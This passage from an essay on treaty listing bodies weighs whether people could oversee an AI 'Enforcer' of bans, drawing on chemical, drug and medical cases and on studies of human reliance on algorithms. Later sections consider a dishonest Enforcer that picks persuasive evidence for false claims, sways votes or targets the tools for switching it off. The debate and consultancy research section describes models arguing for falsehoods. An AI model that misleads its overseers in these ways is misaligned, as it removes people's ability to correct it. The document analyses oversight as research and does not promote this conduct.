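Using the Salisbury agent as a weapon was already illegal on the day of the attack, because the Convention defines chemical weapons by a general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules and waterworks use it to treat drinking water, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon.

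A chemical on the schedules can still be lawful. Chemistry World notes that members may make very small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals, under strict supervision, for protective and medical research. In 2010, one member state reported that a pharmaceutical company had been using a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 blistering agent, as an undeclared intermediate in making a painkiller. The Board later found 87 patented processes that used nitrogen mustards as intermediates, though it could not tell how many were in use. An Enforcer ordered to destroy everything on the schedules would have closed the painkiller factory.

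The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and where inspectors look. As Costanzi Research explains, adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1 brought them under the Convention's strictest rules on declaration and inspection. The OPCW (2020) issued guidance on the resulting declarations and inspections. Member states then had to bring their own laws into line. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office first asked whether anyone in the country made or used the chemicals, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. It found nobody, so the change would cost Australian industry nothing, and the new regulations took effect on 7 June 2020. Although Canada had been one of the proposers, the Canadian text says the change entered into force there on 5 February 2021.

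This division of labour explains why a delay of 600 days was tolerable. The general ban applied throughout, despite a gap in the inspection system. If the Enforcer could act only against listed technologies, the same delay would leave the world unprotected from a technology awaiting a vote. The Convention has no emergency listing like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, but the general ban makes one less necessary.

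The short list also limits what inspectors can find. In 2012 the Board warned that inspection teams could analyse samples for toxic chemicals outside the schedules only by sending the samples to specialised laboratories. It called this a weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. Mogl added that inspectors might miss other potential weapons if the OPCW limited its reference database to scheduled chemicals. The Enforcer would have the opposite problem, because it would see everything but have orders to ignore most of it.

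### The agent that poisoned Navalny

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. He was taken to Germany for treatment, and the German government asked the OPCW for help. Analysis of his samples revealed another Novichok-type nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries.

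An addition covering hundreds of billions of molecules had missed the next one used. The agent resembled two entries, but one of them, which came from the Russian proposal, names a single molecule, so even a close relative falls outside it. Nobody has shown that the poisoner chose the agent to stay off the list. It may have been what was available. But the case shows how small a change can put a molecule outside a list, and Kelle concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, will ever be complete.

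The attack on Navalny was still a use of chemical weapons under the general-purpose criterion. But because the agent was not listed, no state had to declare a laboratory that made it, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it before the attack.

Broad entries are also difficult to apply. A chemist can usually tell whether a molecule fits the description of a family, but Kelle doubts that customs officers and other officials can. Software could do it for them, though states would first have to agree on how to test and approve it. Most officials would then accept the program's answer, so its designers would in practice hold some of the power to interpret the list.

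### Exact lists and broad criteria

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no list. It banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so nobody could escape the ban by altering a molecule. But it provided for no inspectors and no body to decide what "analogous" covered. States disagreed for decades about tear gas and weedkillers, both of which American forces used in Vietnam. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly resolved, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered both. The United States voted against the resolution and kept to its own interpretation.

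The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled the argument about tear gas by forbidding it in warfare and allowing it for law enforcement. They did not define "law enforcement", and a similar argument began over what the term covered. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. The Scientific Advisory Board later objected to calling such chemicals "non-lethal", because any chemical is toxic at a high enough dose and nobody can spread a gas evenly through a building. By 2012 it considered the technical discussion exhausted. Governments still had to settle what they had agreed to permit, and did not do so until December 2021, when the Conference voted that the police may not use aerosols of this kind.

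These cases pose a dilemma for anyone designing a ban. An exact list lets everyone see what is covered, including people who want to design something just outside it. A broad criterion is much harder to design around, but whoever applies it decides case by case what the ban includes, and so holds much of the power to list. Treaty-following AI agents would face the same dilemma whenever their treaty used general terms.

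Listing a family of chemicals is a compromise between the two, and how well it works depends on what else the family contains. States could readily accept listing 300 billion molecules because hardly anyone wanted them. The Board had found no commercial source or current use for any of the families it reviewed. With the self-copying water filters, an entry broad enough to cover every dangerous version might also ban versions that would save many lives. The listing body would therefore have to draw a much finer distinction, which would leave more room for evasion.

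The Convention avoids part of the dilemma by using the list and the criterion for different purposes. The list determines what is subject to declarations and routine inspection, which need a clear test. The criterion determines what is illegal, and applying it usually means judging what somebody intended. An Enforcer that reported unlisted dangers and waited for a vote would work similarly, but the listing body would need to act much faster than the Conference did on Novichoks.

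Using the general-purpose criterion to direct the Enforcer's force would be far riskier. Under that criterion, whether a toxic chemical is lawful depends on its owner's purpose, so the machine would have to judge the intentions of every chemist in the world. Even if it judged them well, nobody else could easily check its judgments.

### Using AI to find what the schedules miss

Exact lists were harder to evade when finding a new nerve agent required a state weapons programme. In 2012 the Board thought the pharmaceutical industry's growing databases of new chemicals did not raise the risk in proportion to their size. Most of the data came from tests outside living bodies, and turning a toxic chemical into a weapon would still take much work.

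The 2026 working group was more worried. Its report describes an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model. The model then proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. Other AI tools can now plan how to make a molecule, and automated laboratories can carry out experiments for customers elsewhere. The group concluded that such tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

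It also wanted the OPCW to use these methods first. Thousands of chemicals related to known weapons may be about as deadly and fall outside the present controls. AI models could predict which of them are most toxic and what detector readings they would produce, so that inspectors could recognise a new agent the first time anyone used it. Models could also search for ways to make known agents from unscheduled ingredients, which the group called "blind spots" in the inspection system. The report suggests this work might identify chemicals to consider in future changes to the schedules.

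An AI system would then be doing much of what a proposer does, even though none of the group's sixteen recommendations changes who may propose a chemical or vote on it. A member state would still have to adopt any candidate a model found. But if a model found thousands of candidates, diplomats could not study them all. The staff would have to choose which ones to show them, probably using the model's own ranking, and a molecule near the bottom would have little chance of reaching a vote.

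A ranking's usefulness depends on the model's accuracy. The report cites a system that predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test with an average accuracy of 87 per cent. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81 per cent of the time. Suppose a model were 87 per cent accurate on both dangerous and harmless chemicals, and it screened 100,000 molecules, of which 100 were dangerous. It would flag 87 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 13,000 of the others, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be right. The proportion would be much higher among close relatives of known nerve agents, where the working group proposes to look first.

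The group insisted that people stay in charge of verification. One of its guiding principles is "Experts retain final authority; AI augments, not replaces." It wrote this mainly with office work in mind. About 90 states send the OPCW declarations about their chemical facilities and activities, ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff have to enter the data by hand. The group recommends an AI system that would translate the declarations, extract the figures and help staff spot inconsistencies, such as an export that the receiving country never reported. Staff would approve every record and decide what it meant. The software would not be allowed to correct even an obvious typing error, because the state's own words have legal force.

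This arrangement should work well for declarations, since a reviewer who doubts a figure can check the page it came from. A prediction that an unmade molecule would be deadly can't be checked against a source. Testing it would require making the molecule, which is dangerous and which the Convention tightly restricts if the molecule is already on Schedule 1. An expert who can't run the test has final authority over the prediction but little basis for rejecting it. The principle is therefore harder to follow where AI supplies knowledge that the experts lack, as it would in the search for unlisted chemicals, than where it only saves labour.

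Even with better AI, evaders would still try to get past inspectors. The report warns that someone could deliberately design a dangerous molecule that an AI detection system would classify as harmless. Replacing an exact list with an AI model might close many loopholes, but people would then look for gaps in the model, and outsiders may find those harder to see than gaps in a published list.

### An enforcer weaker than the states it inspects

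The biggest difference between the OPCW and the Enforcer is that the OPCW can do little without governments' cooperation. After Navalny's poisoning, Russia initially proposed that an OPCW team visit to help clarify what had happened. The Director-General repeatedly confirmed that a team was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia. Kelle writes that Russia quickly replied with a long collection of documents that did not answer them. The following month 55 states repeated the request.

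They could have gone further and demanded a challenge inspection, in which inspectors examine a suspected site at another member's request, but as of 2022 they had not done so. Kelle doubted that an inspection would prove who had used the agent and was certain it would divide the members further. Referring the matter to the Security Council would have achieved little, because Russia has a veto there.

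Member states can also remove an enforcer they dislike. In April 2002 the Conference dismissed the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, but he did not return to the job. If a Director-General had tried to stretch the schedules to cover a powerful country's laboratories, that country could have refused entry to inspectors, withheld its funding or campaigned for his removal.

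Governments have therefore never had to find out whether they could hold the OPCW to the list if it resisted. Their usual difficulty is getting a suspected state to cooperate with it. The OPCW's inability to compel states also makes the general-purpose criterion much safer than it would be if the Enforcer applied it, because the Enforcer could impose its own answer about whether a use of a chemical is legal before the listing body had met. When OPCW members disagree about such a question, nobody can impose an answer while they argue, as they did for nineteen years after the Moscow theatre siege.

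## How often political bodies follow or refuse their expert advisers

The votes on Novichok agents are too few to show how governments usually treat expert advice. The UN drug treaties offer a longer record, because a commission of governments has been adding drugs to their lists since 1964. Two treaties on hazardous chemicals, both in force since 2004, work in a similar way. If governments simply defer to advisers who know more than they do, they should approve nearly everything the experts recommend. In some of these bodies they do, but in another they have failed to list one kind of asbestos since 2006, although they agreed that year that it meets the criteria.

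### The drug conventions

The main drug treaties, of 1961 and 1971, divide the work among four parties. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a drug with the help of a committee of independent scientists. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 elected member states, decides whether to put the drug on a schedule. The International Narcotics Control Board monitors how well the treaties work, and national governments write and enforce the laws. Either WHO or a member state can start the process, but according to WHO (2007), no drug can come under international control until WHO has evaluated it. WHO's scientists therefore have much more power to propose controls than the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board does.

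The Commission's decisions bind all members of the treaty, including those that voted against them. Gimenez Corte (2010), in *The Forms of International Institutional Law*, notes that states have very rarely given an international organisation this kind of power. Listing a drug requires at least 35 votes under the 1971 treaty but only a simple majority under the 1961 treaty.

The 1971 treaty is also meant to separate facts from values. In the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1993), WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", while the Commission also weighs economic, social, legal and other factors. If WHO finds that a sedative is addictive and has little medical use, the Commission is not allowed to overrule its reading of the clinical evidence. But it may still leave the sedative off the list, perhaps because policing a ban would cost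 too much.

This is close to the division that supporters of human listing want, but it is hard to enforce, since a delegate who doubts the science can vote no and cite social factors. WHO's role under the treaty also goes beyond science, because it includes judging how serious a social problem the drug causes and recommending controls.

The Commission's records suggest that in its early years it approved WHO's recommendations with little scrutiny. In 1964 it adopted a set of changes that WHO had recommended. Gimenez Corte shows that it recorded this binding decision in a few paragraphs of its annual report, in vaguer language than it used for resolutions with no legal force. One of the substances it added, pethidine intermediate C, was already on the list under its chemical name, though somebody may have wanted the common name there too. The following year the Commission agreed to take urgent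 decisions by post, and it is now difficult to establish when it made its decisions on several drugs. WHO's advice may still have been good.

The Commission followed WHO's advice less closely in 2020. In March it accepted all of WHO's latest recommendations and placed twelve substances under control, according to WHO (2020). Eleven were new psychoactive substances, and most of the twelve had little or no medical value. In December it considered eight recommendations on cannabis and adopted only one, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). The vote removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, which is for drugs considered especially dangerous. The change had little practical effect because cannabis stayed on Schedule I and so remained subject to all the treaty's controls.

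The governments had taken plenty of time over the decision. WHO sent its recommendations in January 2019, and the Commission postponed the vote that March, partly because the United States and other members objected, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves WHO recommendation removing cannabis*. The Commission then held meetings attended by more than 600 experts from over 100 countries.

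If each substance in March counts as one recommendation, the Commission accepted 13 of 20 that year, or 65 per cent, but neither meeting's acceptance rate was close to that. Delegates deferred to WHO on synthetic drugs that few of them had heard of and hardly anyone wanted to sell legally. They knew more about cannabis, and their governments had strong views on it. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts both results, because a boss in the model overrules a subordinate only when the boss is informed and wants something different. The votes don't show whether knowledge or political interest mattered more.

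The Commission has continued to accept WHO's advice on less familiar drugs. In March 2026 it listed two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid, as WHO (2026) had recommended. At the same session it considered the coca leaf. Bolivia, whose constitution treats the leaf as part of the national heritage, had earlier tried to remove it from international control. WHO's committee found that chewing the leaf and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks, but it recommended keeping the leaf on Schedule I because people can easily and profitably turn it into cocaine.

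Since WHO proposed no change, the Commission did not need to vote. The experts' answer therefore stood, although how much to restrict a fairly harmless tradition in order to limit the supply of cocaine is largely a question of values. A count of votes would miss this case, even though WHO's power to propose had a large effect on the outcome.

Governments sometimes seek bans that their expert advisers oppose. China proposed international controls on ketamine, an anaesthetic that hospitals in poor countries rely on, although WHO had advised against them. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2015) discussed how a negative recommendation from WHO would affect the Commission's power to list the drug, and in March 2015 the Commission postponed the decision. Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma had already warned in *Scheduling in the international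 drug control system* (2014) that governments were sidelining WHO in scheduling decisions. *How Drug Control Policy and Practice Undermine Access to Controlled Medicines* (2017) reports that the Commission had rejected the expert committee's advice several times.

### Two chemical treaties with opposite records

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that stay in the environment for years and build up in living things. The milder Rotterdam Convention lets people keep making and selling a listed chemical, but exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it.

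Under both the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions, a committee of experts recommends chemicals for listing, and a conference of all the member states decides. The two conferences now meet together every two years. If Stockholm's members can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can list a chemical, and a state that loses the vote can generally opt out of the new entry. Rotterdam's members, however, can add a chemical only by consensus, so a single state can block it.

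The table compares recent decisions with what the experts recommended. The figures for the chemical treaties come from *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022) and *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), two conference reports by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental negotiations.

| Body | Meeting | Changes the experts recommended | Changes adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Narcotic Drugs | March 2020 | 12 | 12 |
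| Commission on Narcotic Drugs | December 2020 | 8 | 1 |
| Commission on Narcotic Drugs | March 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| Stockholm Convention | 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| Stockholm Convention | 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Stockholm Convention | 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| Rotterdam Convention | 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| Rotterdam Convention | 2023 | 7 | 1 |
| Rotterdam Convention | 2025 | 10 | 2 |

Members of the Stockholm Convention followed their experts every time, while members of the Rotterdam Convention did so in 5 of 24 cases, or 21 per cent. But a chemical that fails at Rotterdam is usually considered again at the next conference, so the 24 cases involve only 13 chemicals. Five of those 13 are now listed, or 38 per cent. Two of the five, the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion, were listed in 2025 after a ten-year delay.

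In 2025 Stockholm's members agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Days later, Rotterdam's members could not agree even to share information about it when it was traded. The voting rule probably explains much of the difference. A lack of expertise can't, because most governments belong to both treaties. A few objectors at Stockholm know they could be outvoted, so they have good reason to bargain for exemptions, whereas at Rotterdam they can block a listing. Some delegates gave another reason, saying that a second listing might interfere with treaties that already controlled the chemical well.

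Stockholm's perfect score also leaves out a good deal of disagreement, because the table counts a government as following the advice even if it accepts a listing and then exempts its own main use of the chemical. At the 2025 conference, governments asked for many exemptions that the expert committee had not considered necessary. One delegate complained that the requests "bypassed rigorous review" and made the committee's work seem irrelevant. The EU asked others to stop making such requests, although an observer recalled that the EU had requested defence-related exemptions itself.

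The governments also did not always understand what they were changing. The experts had defined a group of industrial chemicals called medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use to make plastics flexible. The conference reopened the definition, and the talks ran into the second week, after many delegations' specialists had gone home. According to the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, only a few of the remaining delegates really understood the technical details. The others kept negotiating instead of accepting the experts' definition, presumably because they knew which industries at home a broad definition would hurt.

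The experts have most influence over the chemicals that never reach a vote. In September 2025, Rotterdam's committee examined 35 national notifications about 18 pesticides and three proposals on particular pesticide formulations. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), the committee found that many of the notifications and all three proposals failed the treaty's criteria, often because a country had banned a pesticide without evaluating the risks under its own conditions of use. The committee recommended listing only one pesticide, methyl-parathion, according to the BRS Conventions, the treaties' joint secretariat. Governments can refuse to list methyl-parathion when they next meet in Panama City, tentatively in April 2027, but they won't vote on the pesticides that the committee turned down.

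The committee was due to consider another 14 chemicals in September 2026, 13 of them pesticides, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026). Pesticides also account for almost all the chemicals that governments have failed to agree on.

### An agency that knows as much as its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside doctors and scientists about some of the medicines it reviews, but it is free to ignore their votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) compared the votes with the agency's decisions from 2010 to 2021. The two matched 88 per cent of the time. When a committee favoured a new drug, the agency approved it 97 per cent of the time, but when a committee opposed one, the agency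 turned it down only 67 per cent of the time.

Some of the overall agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees may come from committees following the agency, rather than the agency deferring to them. The agency is usually at least as well informed as its advisers, because its staff spend months on a company's data before a committee meets for a day or two. Staff also decide which drugs to send to a committee, write the questions and supply their own analysis of the evidence. A panel of human experts that got its evidence from the Enforcer would have the same problem.

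### What a high rate of agreement can prove

Suppose experts make 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are mistaken. One listing body refuses 10 of them for reasons unrelated to their quality. On average, it will refuse nine sound recommendations and one mistaken one. A second body studies every recommendation and refuses only the 10 mistaken ones. Both bodies agree with their experts 90 per cent of the time, although the first is useless as a check and the second is perfect. If the experts had made no mistakes, a perfect body would have agreed with them every time.

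Experts can also raise their acceptance rate by proposing only what will pass, as Aghion and Tirole warn. Rotterdam's committee doesn't do this, since governments keep refusing what it recommends. WHO didn't do it with cannabis either. It is harder to rule out at Stockholm, where a committee whose recommendations had always been accepted might be reluctant to risk a refusal.

A better test is what happened when the advice turned out to be wrong. The Stockholm Convention has one clear case, UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. During the experts' review, an airline industry association assured them that the industry was already moving to alternatives for certain tapes and adhesives. The experts therefore saw no need for an exemption, and in 2023 the conference agreed to eliminate the chemical. The association was wrong, and the chemical turned up in these products on nearly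 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries, though each aircraft contained only eight or nine grams.

More than 180 governments could have caught this error before the vote, and none did. This is only weak evidence that they approved the experts' advice without checking it, because a careful government might also have believed an industry about its own products. As far as anyone knows, the experts judged the chemical's dangers correctly and were wrong only about who still needed it. In 2025 the conference reopened the entry for the first time in the treaty's history and added an exemption. It could correct the mistake because aircraft makers noticed the problem and nobody had forcibly destroyed their stocks in the meantime.

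Refusals need the same test, though the result may never be known. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether a trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency approved the drug the following June anyway, reasoning that it cleared a protein from the brain and so would probably help patients. Three members of the committee resigned. In 2024 the manufacturer gave up the drug and ended the trial meant to show whether it helped, so nobody knows for certain which side was right.

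An Enforcer's listing body would have even fewer outcomes to learn from. Nobody would be allowed to build a banned technology to show that it was harmless. If the body failed to ban a technology that could end civilisation, it might discover the mistake too late to learn from it.

### Refusing sound advice

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, but people still mine it and use it in pipes and roofing. The Rotterdam Convention's experts recommended listing it, and in 2006 the conference agreed that it met the criteria. Governments have blocked the listing ever since. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected in 2011, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. In 2023 the opponents were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen. In 2025, six of the 167 members opposed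 the listing.

Canada's position seems to have depended on its chrysotile industry. The country had exported chrysotile for more than a century, but its last mines stopped work in 2011. The next year the government announced that it would no longer oppose the listing, although the medical evidence had hardly changed in the meantime.

Other members have tried to bypass the objectors. In 2017 some proposed letting a 75 per cent majority list a chemical, but governments that supported the asbestos trade blocked the change, according to Hazards, a magazine close to the trade unions. The American physician Arthur Frank, quoted in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*, called the result "the tyranny of the minority". In 2023 the conference voted on a separate list for chemicals that the experts had recommended but a few states had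 blocked. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed.

Some refusals have better reasons. Brazil argues that Rotterdam's experts keep recommending chemicals on the basis of poor national decisions, and the committee's own rejections in 2025 suggest that many of the notifications it receives are weak. This can't excuse the refusal to list chrysotile or the weedkiller acetochlor, since the conference had formally agreed that both met the criteria. But the treaty doesn't oblige governments to list every chemical that meets the criteria, and a poor country may sincerely think that cheap weedkiller is worth the risk. The problem is that the consensus rule lets such a country block the listing for everyone else, including importers who only want to be asked before the chemical is shipped to them.

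Governments also resist listings because a listing now has consequences beyond those set out in the treaty. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats any pesticide on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and another international agreement aims to end the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina says that private certifiers treat a listing as a ban, which keeps its farmers out of some markets. Observers at the conference replied that the certifiers had often acted before any listing. Governments have fought for two decades over a duty to inform importers, so they would probably fight much harder over a listing that sent the Enforcer into their factories.

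They would have less reason to fight over a technology that nobody sells yet. The drug commission readily lists synthetic drugs with no lawful market, and states agreed to add billions of possible nerve agents to the chemical weapons schedules because industry did not need them. A listing body would therefore find it easiest to ban a technology early, before companies had invested in it and voters depended on it. But at that stage few people outside the Enforcer would understand the technology, so the members would be most likely to approve whatever the Enforcer proposed.

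The same listing body could fail in both ways. It might ban the self-copying machines while they were still a chemist's idea, on evidence that only the Enforcer could assess. If evidence against the filters came after twenty countries relied on them for their water supply, those countries would have strong reason to dispute it, and under Rotterdam's rule any one of them could keep the filters off the list.

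## Whether people can check an adviser that knows more than they do

The voting records of treaty bodies seldom show whether the experts were right, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments would catch bad advice. Experiments are better suited to this, because researchers usually know the correct answers and can make the adviser wrong on purpose. The advisers in these experiments are risk scores, medical software and chatbots, all much weaker than the Enforcer would be.

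### Bail judges and their algorithms

American courts often give bail judges a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence before trial. Many judges also get a recommendation to release or detain, which they can override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what happened when judges in one US city did override them. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

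A judge may override the algorithm because they are more or less willing to take risks, which isn't a mistake. To allow for this, the researchers worked out what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. The rate of misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

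The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', but they paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems. The weaker judges were more easily distracted. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next.

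These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a panel that disagrees with a better-informed adviser is usually wrong. But they also suggest that a person who knows less overall can still improve on a machine by using information it lacks. A bail judge, for example, can learn things about a defendant that are missing from the algorithm's data. Members of a listing body would rarely know anything about a laboratory that the Enforcer didn't, though they might know better what their own countries would accept.

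Most of these algorithms are not very accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, gives accuracy scores of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One study in the review found that a common tool made more mistakes than judges working without it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that college advisers helped their students by using their own judgement alongside an algorithm. So people can sometimes improve on a weak adviser, but they would probably find it much harder to improve on a strong one.

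A recommendation can change decisions even if it contains no new information. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky could see each defendant's predicted risk but received no recommendation. A new policy then added a recommendation not to demand money bail if the risk was low or moderate, without changing how risk was predicted. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendations by themselves increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The share of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, although judges could already see that they were low-risk.

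Albright's results fit the theory that following a recommendation protects a judge from blame. Members of a listing body would feel more pressure than judges to follow recommendations. A delegate who wrongly voted against the Enforcer might have helped cause a catastrophe, while one who voted with it could say that everyone had trusted the machine. The Enforcer could therefore influence a vote just by announcing how it would vote.

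People who supervise a machine may also intervene at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene in the least accurate recommendations.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A good way to test whether people can check a machine is to see what they do when they are right and it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatologists and trainees from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own.

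With the advice, the doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time.

Doctors kept their own answer far more often when they thought none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23).

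The doctors had good reason to take the sources seriously, because the system was right on 93 per cent of the questions for which most doctors thought a source supported its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. An adviser that makes an honest mistake will often lack good evidence for it, but a dishonest adviser would choose the most convincing evidence it could find for a false claim. So 8 in 23 is probably the better guide to how people would fare against a dishonest Enforcer, though with only 23 cases the true rate could be quite different.

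Suppose the members of a listing body responded to advice as these doctors did. As in the earlier example, assume the Enforcer is right 99 per cent of the time and the members, judging alone, are right 80 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 10 would be wrong. The members would start with the right view on 8 of those and, at the doctors' average rate, keep it on about 5. But they would also start with the wrong view on 198 of the 990 correct recommendations. When the doctors started with the wrong view, they accepted correct advice only 64 per cent of the time, so the members would refuse about 71 of those 198 recommendations.

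The listing body would thus refuse about 14 sound recommendations for every mistake it caught. That isn't worthwhile if the mistakes are ordinary, but it could be well worth it if they include a proposal to ban the tools for switching off the Enforcer.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

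Requiring an AI adviser to explain its advice may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

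Harm from wrong advice can be rare. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations. The pathologists may have caught most of the software's mistakes, or the software may have made few.

One argument for keeping people in charge is that a person and a machine together should do better than either alone. Medical trials give this limited support. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial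 by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

If the same is true of listing, a human vote would do little to make an honest Enforcer's factual judgements more accurate. People would still need the vote to decide questions of value and to catch a dishonest Enforcer. Medical trials are a poor guide to how well people would catch one, because the software in them makes mistakes but isn't designed to mislead anyone.

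### One persuasive adviser, or two that disagree

Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI test advisers that argue for falsehoods. In an arrangement called consultancy, they assign a language model one of two answers to a question, and it tries to persuade a less knowledgeable judge, who can question it, that this answer is correct. The assigned answer is wrong in half of the sessions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in one early experiment made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

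The main alternative is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws they could not find alone, because each model points out the flaws in the other's argument.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their five experiments with human judges, 507 non-experts answered questions on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers designed the experiments so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.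 Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Judges who felt very confident after a debate were right more often than other judges.

The improvement is real but modest. Debate moved people from somewhat below the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing between two options to somewhat above it. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. On a different question about the same topic, judges' accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could also be chance. A listing body that was right about civilisation-ending technologies 58 per cent of the time would be a very weak safeguard.

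A weighted vote among several people who had read a debate was more accurate than individual judgments, at 65.3 per cent compared with 45.8 per cent. But when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed. A listing body of diplomats with similar training might therefore talk its few correct dissenters out of their views.

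Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. Replacing diplomats with a weaker, trusted AI would therefore not reliably solve the problem.

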